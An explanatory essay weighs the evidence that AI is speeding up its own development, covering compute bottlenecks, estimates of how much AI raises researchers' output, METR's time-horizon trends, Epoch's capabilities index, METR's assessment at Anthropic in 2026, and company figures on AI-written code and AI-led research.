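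AI may eventually learn to do the human share as well, but it cannot replace chips as directly. AI research is largely experimental. Testing an idea for a training method means training a model to see whether it works, which uses chips whether the idea came from a person or an AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs took the other 10%.

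### A fixed stock of chips

The elasticity between labour and compute is σ if companies use σ% more compute per researcher when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. The table shows how research effort changes when a company multiplies its labour, human or AI, and keeps its chips fixed. It assumes that labour and compute start with equal weight.

| Elasticity (σ) | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Ceiling |
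|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | none |

An elasticity below 1 limits how far adding AI workers can raise research effort, but the limit can be high. At 0.8, a company that used AI workers to expand its workforce a thousandfold could multiply its research effort more than eightfold. That increase would not sustain itself, but it could still bring a year or two of very fast progress.

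*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) works out what each case means for the loop. If the elasticity is above 1, chips eventually stop limiting research, and the usual condition applies, that r must exceed 1. If it is exactly 1, only labour's share of the research effort feeds back. With a share of 55%, r would have to exceed about 1.8, well above the published estimates of around 1.2. If the elasticity is below 1, chips cap research effort, so software progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as the field advances. But if they did, human researchers alone would set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

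Companies don't hold their compute fixed. Josh You of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold (*Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). Over five years, that growth would far outweigh everything in the table. But over six months, a fourfold annual rate only doubles the stock, so the assumption of fixed chips fits better the faster the takeoff is. AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, as Cunningham and colleagues note. Chips running those agents aren't available for experiments.

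### Two estimates that point in opposite directions

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure the elasticity. They collected data on wages, headcount and compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering 27 company-years, and looked at how each company's compute per employee changed as the price of computing fell relative to wages. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, so the companies seemed able to substitute between compute and employees quite freely.

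Their second specification counts experiments instead of raw computing power. A test on a tiny model may show little about a very large one, so a laboratory might need experiments close to the size of the best current models. Measured this way, the elasticity was −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

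The opposite results come from opposite price trends. A unit of computing got much cheaper relative to the cost of a researcher, while a frontier-sized experiment got more expensive, because frontier models grew faster than computing prices fell. Over the same years, companies spent a rising share of their money on compute. If the price is measured per unit of computing, the rising share means companies were substituting compute for researchers, but if it is measured per frontier-sized experiment, they apparently couldn't do without those experiments even as they got more expensive.

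Neither estimate deserves much trust. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute over time, so they assumed, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. This assumption keeps the number of frontier experiments each company could run constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate fell to 1.49 when they restricted the data to 2020 onwards, and to 0.89, below the threshold of 1, when they priced compute differently. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote with others a year later, describes their earlier findings as inconclusive.

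Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a laboratory could get better evidence by giving its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, though they concede this would be expensive. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Weak links and waiting time

Economists who study growth have long made the same argument. Ramani and Wang, a journalist and an AI researcher, illustrate it with an economy that produces only think-pieces and buildings. If AI makes writing a hundred times faster but doesn't speed up construction, the economy may only double, because think-pieces can't replace buildings. The economist William Baumol made the underlying point in the 1960s, and Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones later applied it to research. In their model, automating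 most of the steps in producing ideas has a very different effect from automating all of them.

Charles Jones, whose growth model the loop arguments borrow, calls the slow steps weak links. He notes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. Computers invert matrices very quickly, for example, but people still decide which matrix to invert (Jones 2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*). Growth accelerates only after AI has taken over the vast majority of the weak links. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti 2026) found, in simulations based on past automation, that weak links slow the growth explosion. A summary from Markus' Academy, a series of economics webinars, puts the delay at about 75 years.

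These forecasts depend heavily on how soon AI takes over the remaining tasks. In Jones's fastest scenario, every task improves as quickly as computer chips have, and growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that automation will come sooner than Jones assumes, and expects growth of at least 30%. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously each takes such bottlenecks.

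The speed of a takeoff in AI capability depends on the weak links inside the laboratory. Almost all of an AI company's work happens on computers, so its chain of necessary tasks is much shorter than the wider economy's. Jones's long delays are therefore weak evidence about how fast AI itself could improve. Cunningham and colleagues model this possibility as a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI rapidly gets better at improving algorithms and other easily checked tasks while the wider economy hardly speeds up. Jones also warns that weak links might hasten the risks even as they slow the benefits, since an attacker needs to break only one link.

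A laboratory can't eliminate the wait for training runs to finish. If a new generation of models takes four months of research and two months for the final training run, even AI researchers who worked instantaneously would only triple the pace, to one generation every two months. More chips can shorten the run, up to a point. The final run of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took 2.788 million chip-hours, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. That is 58 days on 2,000 chips, or about six days on 20,000 if the work divided perfectly. It seldom does, because each training step builds on the one before.

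Tests in the outside world are harder to speed up. Ramani and Wang give the example of a biologist who gets instant summaries of every relevant paper but still has to pipette fluids into test tubes and wait for an ethics board. AI research has fewer steps of this kind. But a company that wants its models to run a business or a laboratory will need to test them on that work, and a faster model won't make customers or cell cultures respond any faster.

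### What eight times the code is worth

If coding is half the job and everything else stays the same, code output can at most double. Yet Anthropic reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code as they used to. In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used this figure to estimate uplift, or how much more a researcher gets done with AI than without it.

Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that a line of code is worth as much as before, that AI gives no help with anything else, and that people divide their time so as to get the most research done. With an elasticity of 1 between coding and other work, people go on spending half their time on each. The uplift is then the square root of eight, or about 2.8. The surprise in the analysis is how little this depends on the elasticity, as one can check by solving the same equations for other values:

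| Elasticity between coding and other work | Speed-up in coding that would yield 8 times the code | Share of time spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 |

Either coding became much faster and people moved on to other bottlenecks, or it became moderately faster and they did much more of it. The uplift is nearly the same in either case. The eightfold figure also counts against the strictest version of the bottleneck argument, in which coding and other work come in fixed proportions. If they did, no speed-up in coding could have produced so much code.

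The uplift estimate depends mostly on the assumed value of a line of code. In an early-2025 trial at METR, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Adjusting for the middle of that range, 1.83, reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4 and the uplift to 2.1. People may also write more code because it has become easy or fun. One programmer told Kwa that they were testing product ideas much faster but finding good ones about as often as before. After allowing for these problems, Kwa gave a central estimate of about 2.5 and judged an uplift above 2 more likely than not.

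Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush accepted that a twofold uplift was plausible but thought Kwa had put too much weight on a single metric. Rush pointed out that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, real output has risen only about 2.5 times. Under Kwa's formula, that makes the uplift roughly 1.6. The extra code is evidence of a real speed-up, but nobody can tell whether the speed-up is modest or large until someone measures what the code is for.

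AI speeds up researchers' work more than it speeds up AI progress, because progress also depends on computing power. Ryan Greenblatt's rule of thumb makes research progress proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute fixed, a labour uplift of 2.83 times speeds up research by 1.77 times, and doubling the speed of research would take an uplift of about 3.5 times. *My picture of the present in AI* gave an earlier estimate that engineering goes 1.6 times faster but AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster, because engineering is only part of research labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and algorithms are only part of AI progress.

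In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) applies Greenblatt's formula to METR's guess that AI accounts for 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration. A company has good reason to buy more compute for experiments when its researchers become more productive, and after Tadepalli allows for this, AI's share falls below half. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but compute for experiments is a separate budget. On Tadepalli's account, AI still contributes to the rest of the speed-up because it is the reason for buying the chips, but that part of the loop can go no faster than chips arrive.

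Cunningham and colleagues find that, for the loop to keep going, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, would have to raise research effort by about 15%. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift after a gain of some 16 points, or 9% a point. That falls short by a factor of a little under two, much less than Naam's five to ten. However, the estimate relies on an uplift figure that Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. They also think the return per point is rising. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year.

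### Getting more from the same chips

People who expect an intelligence explosion have several answers to the shortage of chips. The most common is that laboratories can run smaller experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues past advances and estimates that researchers could have developed half of them with only eight H100s, a standard AI chip at the time. If a laboratory can learn what it needs from a model a thousandth the size of a frontier model, it can run a thousand tests with the computing power that one full-size test would use.

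Extrapolating from small experiments helps less than it seems to. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed thousandfold cut in the compute an experiment needs raises the level of progress but doesn't change the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, so compute becomes a bottleneck again as labour keeps growing. To avoid that, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small tests.

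Some of the most valuable ideas also look unimpressive in small tests. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* discusses experiments comparing the transformer with the older design it replaced. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient at 10^15 operations of training compute, and 26 times as efficient at thirty times that compute. When the results are extrapolated to the largest recent models, most of the gains in the study come from two changes whose benefits grow with scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) likewise finds that advances that depend on compute are often the largest. So the half of past innovations that needed few chips may be less important than the other half.

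However, the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude, and Epoch AI warns against relying too much on one study. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have found ideas that work best at scale because they had the computing power to work at scale, and that with a fixed stock of chips they would have looked for other kinds of ideas.

A second answer is to choose experiments better. A laboratory that wastes most of its runs on bad ideas could get several times as much from the same chips if AI picked the good ones. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers on decisions about what to do next, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, against 50% for models from 2025. The results are worse over a whole project. Salvaggio describes a study from the summer in which agents worked on research questions from unpublished conference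 papers, and the researchers who wrote the papers graded the results. The agents built the experimental setups but kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed. Knowing when to abandon a project is apparently a different skill from judging a single step well, and it would save more compute.

Better algorithms can also let a company do more with the same chips. DeepSeek-V3 needed about a tenth of the chip-hours of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and used weaker chips. Such efficiency gains apply to experiments as well as final training runs. But if the company uses them to train a bigger frontier model, each frontier-sized experiment grows too, and it can run no more of them than before. To run more, it would have to put some of the gains toward experiments instead of always training the largest model it can.

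In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, less than outsiders had generally assumed. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms and not only from more compute, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish inferred that as AI takes on more of the algorithmic research, progress may speed up even if training runs hardly grow.

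This is strong evidence that capability can rise faster than training runs grow, but much weaker evidence that it can do so without more compute for experiments. McCandlish also stressed that compute remains an important foundation of AI research and development, and the algorithmic gains came while Anthropic's compute bill rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Much of that money went on serving customers, and Anthropic has not published how much paid for the experiments behind its better algorithms.

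## How fast measured capability is rising

Capability is easier to measure than the returns to research or the bottlenecks, because anyone with access to a model can test it. Nobody can observe the returns to research directly, and estimates of bottlenecks rely on limited company data. If AI is speeding up its own development, test results should eventually improve faster than they used to. The debate relies mainly on two measures that don't quite agree: METR's time horizon, measured in hours of human work, and the capabilities index, which has no unit.

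### From a stopwatch to a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain how METR arrives at one. It starts with 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, such as writing a function or training a classifier, and a program scores each result. Engineers attempt the same tasks against the clock, typically about four attempts per task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For 29% of the tasks it had no valid timings and used an expert's figure instead. It then runs each model on the tasks and fits a curve:

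log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person t minutes, α is higher for stronger models, and β describes how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The chance is one half when the right-hand side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page of current results, also gives 80% horizons, which are much shorter. For illustration, a model with α = 7 and β = 0.7 has a 50% horizon of 17 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over four hours.

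The horizon does not measure how long the AI works by itself, and a model might finish a 17-hour task in twenty minutes. The figure applies to tasks like the ones in METR's set, which come with full instructions and an automatic score, so a 17-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do half of all jobs of that length. It leaves out work in which someone first has to find out what a client wants, or in which nobody can tell for months whether the result was any good.

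The scale is also uneven. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. They found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR put GPT-4o, released in May 2024, at about six minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months later, at about an hour. Most of that increase fell within this easier range, so time horizons may have exaggerated progress in 2024. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend, though. METR's fit doesn't use release dates, so the method could not have produced the trend by itself.

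### Doubling times since March 2025

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best models had horizons of about an hour, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the task set and more than doubled the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added harder tasks and reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

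| Tasks | Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original set | 2019 onwards | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Original set | 2023 onwards | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| Revised set, January 2026 | 2023 onwards | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Original set | 2024 onwards | 109 days | 10-fold |
| Revised set, January 2026 | 2024 onwards | 89 days | 17-fold |
| New set, November 2026 | Latest trend | about 3.6 months | 10-fold |

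Horizons have clearly grown faster since about 2024 than before, but the table contains little evidence of a second acceleration after that. The November figure shows about the same pace as METR's earlier figure for models since 2024 on its original tasks, and a slower pace than the figure on its revised tasks. The choice of tasks can change the measured pace as much as a real change in pace would. The January revision lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper although the models were the same.

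One explanation for the faster growth since 2024 is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is trained to do more of what scored well. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizeable part of computing budgets and companies can no longer expand it so quickly. The November doubling time shows no slowdown yet.

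The horizons are much less certain than their growth rate. By early 2026 the best models could do almost every task in the set, and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The same month, METR (2026) described a correction to its statistics that had lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

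In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the human timings and found the same pattern. A systematic error in those timings could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. Yet the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same amount shifts the trend line without changing its slope. The slope could still be biased if METR tended to give the harder tasks to stronger engineers, because their quick times would make long tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

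With its new tasks, METR can again measure the best public models, which now reach up to 27 hours. This figure is not comparable with the old ones. In January, METR put Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 5.3 hours. An increase from 5.3 to 27 hours in a year is fivefold, half of what a doubling time of 3.6 months implies. The change of tasks probably explains most of the difference, so only a trend within one set of tasks means much.

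### An index without a unit

Epoch AI's capabilities index, the ECI, uses a statistical method from educational testing. It assigns each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, and the gap between the two determines the model's expected score. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no useful test in common, since the newer one gets nearly full marks on anything the older one could attempt. Epoch can still place both on one scale because models released in between took overlapping tests. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the index can combine many benchmarks because it isn't tied to an outside quantity such as human time, but that this also makes its points harder to interpret. Anthropic's version, the AECI, also includes models the company has not released.

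Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to the way people read such charts. "Twice as fast" makes sense only on a scale where each point represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same amount of warming. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. The objection applies to the acceleration factor, which is a ratio of two slopes. Moving the zero of the index or resizing all its points equally would not change the ratio, but stretching some parts of the scale more than others would. Suppose the index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19. If a point near the top represents about half as much real improvement as a point lower down, capability is not rising any faster than before. If a point near the top represents more improvement than a lower one, the real acceleration is greater than the measured one. The index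 alone can't show which is true.

Revenue has a natural unit, and no company can raise it by training for a test. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) found that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in the first part of 2026. This apparent acceleration may come from adding two steady trends together. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the combined rate rose as Anthropic became a larger part of the total. A chart of the best models from all companies can bend upwards for the same reason.

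### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

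The public part of the case rests on the AECI. METR found that the AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the recent rate, Anthropic's models gain in one year what would earlier have taken nearly two. The interval accounts for chance but not for the choice of method, and the factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied the method.

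The estimated speed-up fell from 1.9 for Anthropic's models alone to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case its trend line starts too low and 1.9 overstates the speed-up. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make Anthropic's trend line the better guide. The published figures don't show which explanation is right.

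Overall, METR judged the speed-up to be roughly twofold and would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3, but this judgement covers only well-specified tasks. News reports tended to leave out that limit. AP (2026), for example, made the broader claim that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

An acceleration of that size should also appear in time horizons. If horizons grow exponentially while the index rises in a straight line, a slope 1.9 times as steep would cut a doubling time of 109 days to 57. Even the factor of 1.4 for all developers would cut it to 78 days, but METR's latest figure for public models is still about 110. The two measures could both be right, since one company's internal models may have sped up more than everyone's public ones, and a line fitted over several years responds slowly to a change in its last few months. Still,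 the time horizons don't confirm the acceleration in the index, and outsiders can check them more easily than the index.

### How METR arrived at 80%

METR guesses that AI accounts for 80% of the increase in pace. If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2, it would now be 1.2 without AI. METR calls this guess substantially uncertain and applies it only to the present. Other factors probably played a larger part when the pace first picked up in late 2025, which would make AI's share over the whole year lower.

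METR's published reasoning mostly rules out explanations for the acceleration. METR had Anthropic's figures for training compute and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Training compute was also growing in the earlier period, so the earlier slope already includes the effect of that growth, and compute could make the line steeper only by growing faster than before.

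Anthropic redacted METR's positive reasons for crediting AI, and ruling out another cause is not enough to show that AI was responsible. METR says that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret it.

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted material. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) tests whether the claim is coherent by calculating how much AI would have to speed up each researcher. If training compute and algorithms each used to supply half of the progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. If algorithms supplied two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. If research labour and compute for experiments matter equally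 to better algorithms, and that compute also keeps growing at its old rate, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up in algorithms. Cotra allows for some of the acceleration having other causes and assumes algorithms improve two to three times as fast, which requires four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she estimates that the uplift needed today is perhaps tenfold.

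Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 from internal models, and Cotra thinks the two numbers line up surprisingly well. But staff estimates are a poor check. Cunningham and colleagues thought even the earlier figure of four was very likely too high, and in July Thomas Kwa estimated about 2.5 from code output. Run forwards from 2.5, Cotra's calculation gives algorithmic progress about 1.6 times as fast and overall progress only 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. Either the uplift rose steeply between July and October, or Kwa's figure was too low, or something besides AI labour is contributing more to the speed-up than METR supposes.

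Compute for experiments is the obvious candidate. Tadepalli quotes an Anthropic researcher who said that people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see which ones stick. After accounting for the chips used in those extra experiments, METR's 80% splits into 44% for AI and 36% for compute, with the other 20% unexplained. The split assumes that Anthropic could get more chips at a steady cost. If the cost of an extra chip rose about 2.5 times with every doubling, Anthropic would have bought far fewer, and AI's share would return to 80%. Chips were scarce in 2026, so AI's true share is probably between 44% and 80%.

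### Whether Mythos was a single jump

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored well above the trend. It arrived about halfway through the year that METR examined, which complicates the measurement because a single jump in the middle of a period makes a fitted line steeper even if the pace before and after it is the same. Suppose an index rises by 10 points a year and one model adds an extra 5 points at midyear. A straight line fitted to evenly spaced models will then have a slope of 17.5 points a year, so progress will look 1.75 times as fast.

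Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that this account fits the public models. The models that came after Mythos provide a test. If Mythos was a one-off, they should have improved at the old rate, and adding them to the data should have lowered the estimate. Instead, the estimate rose from about 1.7 in an earlier system card (the report that Anthropic publishes with a new model) to 1.9 once METR included newer internal models, though this increase is well within the margin of error.

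One of those newer models was an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In a separate evaluation, METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic and on a task based on a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

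Mythos also belonged to a new class of model, larger than Anthropic's Opus line. The jump may have come from this increase in size, in which case progress will slow again once model size returns to its usual trend. METR's finding about training compute is good evidence against this explanation for the whole year, but weaker evidence against it for Mythos alone, since a company can use a lot of compute on one model while its total training compute stays on trend.

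The best evidence against a single jump therefore comes from models that outsiders cannot test. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that the acceleration is visible only if one counts these internal models. He may be right, but inconsistent dating could exaggerate the acceleration. Public models are usually dated by their release, which can come months after the company finishes them. If a chart used release dates for the older models and completion dates for the newest, the most recent gains would seem to have taken less time than they did. With a lag of three months, twelve months of progress would seem to have taken nine, and the pace would appear to have risen by a third with no real change. An outside group could rule this out if Anthropic published completion dates and scores for all its models.

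### Tasks with an answer key

Companies might also have raised their scores by training for the tests, which they could do without cheating. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, and benchmarks need checkable answers too, so models tend to be trained and tested on the same kinds of task.

Epoch AI looked for acceleration on several measures and found it on three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It did not find the same acceleration on WeirdML V2, which tests models on machine-learning problems without external tools, a set-up that recent training has not focused on. A speed-up confined to the skills that companies train hardest would produce this pattern. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models (those trained to work through a problem before answering) arrived, so it could easily have missed a change.

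In its November report, METR tests the same worry with tasks that call for judgement. On its coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. Models did much worse when METR asked them to design new tests of AI, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

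Tests on ordinary office work gave similar results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Naam found a similar gap between benchmarks and real work inside OpenAI and Google.

These findings are mostly about how good models are now, and a model can be poor at something while improving at it quickly. Kinniment and colleagues do find improvement on tasks that are hard to score. To show that the speed-up is limited to checkable tasks, someone would have to score the same messy work over several generations of models. The failure at designing tests matters more to the feedback loop than the failure in philosophy. Much of AI research has checkable results, but deciding what to measure is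 part of the job, and so far people have to do it.

### Faster, but perhaps only once

The second reading of "underway", that progress is faster than before, is well supported for Anthropic's models on well-specified tasks. The support is weaker for the industry as a whole, where the factor is 1.4 and time horizons show no recent change, and weaker still for work that needs judgement. The third reading, that AI is causing the speed-up, is more likely true than not. How much of the speed-up AI causes depends on evidence that Anthropic has redacted and on whether AI gets the credit for experiments it made worth running. Nothing here supports the fifth reading, that superintelligence is months away, and METR doubts that even Mythos 5.2 can fully automate AI research.

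A self-sustaining loop, the fourth reading, requires the pace to keep rising, and one year of data can hardly show that. If the earlier pace was 10 index points a year, a steady pace 1.9 times as fast adds 19 points over the year. A pace that climbs evenly from 1.3 to 2.5 times the earlier one also adds 19, and the two paths are only 1.5 points apart at midyear. They would separate over the next six months, when the steady pace would add 9.5 points and the climbing one, if it kept climbing at the same rate, would add 14.

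## How much of the research AI does inside the companies

Since the spring of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how much of their research AI does, which benchmark scores don't measure. Almost all of these figures come from the companies' own records, and several rely on an AI model's judgments.

### What Anthropic counts

Anthropic's best-known figure is that Claude wrote more than 80% of its merged code as of May 2026. This is the share of lines entering its production codebase that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write, run and correct code by itself. Anthropic considers 80% conservative because its attribution has gaps and the remaining lines include files that other software generated. Its leaders had publicly estimated 90% or more, but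 their estimates included scripts and experimental code. In an October securities filing, the company put Claude's share of code contributions in September above 90%, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026).

The share is already above 90% and can't rise much further, but output per engineer can. Lines merged per engineer per day were flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. According to the October filing, daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. If the two figures measure the same thing, output rose more than fivefold in one quarter. But METR, which was at Anthropic for part of that quarter, found models improving at about twice their old pace, so either the company changed how it counts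 code or lines of code now have little to do with results.

The extra code does not seem to be junk. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, October 2026) followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, it compared 192 engineers who had taken up agents (AI systems that carry out a task over many steps) with 74 who had not. Engineers deleted or reverted agent-written code no more often than human-written code. But code that nobody uses can also remain in a codebase. The engineers also chose when to adopt agents, as the study acknowledges, and someone with a lot of code to write has more reason to start.

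By August, agents that employees had started themselves were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, and in the research teams they were working 19. An hour of agent time is worth much less than an hour of a researcher's, partly because people can't keep up with the agents. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Managing agents rose from 10% to 22% of work.

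### Who leads the work

In September Anthropic began to publish a measure closer to research itself. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of the company's AI research and development done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and where its computing power goes. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from 1% in March, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). Anthropic's own figure for February was under 1%. People and AI worked together on more than 90% of the research, and about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on the main internal platform.

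On Epoch AI's scale, "leads" means less than full autonomy, and Claude did not work fully autonomously in any part of what Anthropic measured. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings. If they overrated AI's contribution, the 26% would be too high, but so would the earlier figures. The rise is therefore better evidence than the 26% itself, provided that Anthropic rated every month in the same way.

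### What OpenAI reports

When OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it described the model as instrumental in creating itself. Its staff had used early versions to debug the training run, manage the deployment and diagnose test results. This was real help, but people were running the project, and OpenAI gave no figure for the time it saved.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers now often run several agents at once, contribute code faster and run more experiments. The company expects overall progress to lag behind these measures, because research has many potential bottlenecks. People still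 set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

This intern could be consistent with the internal OpenAI estimate that Naam used, which put the strongest models at about twelve minutes of work. That estimate required success 80% of the time, and a system can finish some tasks that take days while still needing help with more than a fifth of the tasks that take half an hour.

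OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* (2026) report, from November, divides its measures into inputs, process and outputs. Inputs include the use of agents and its cost relative to human labour. Outputs include lines of code, experiments and OpenAI's version of the capabilities index. Only the index measures whether the models got better. Code and experiments are intermediate products, and a company can have more of both without a better model.

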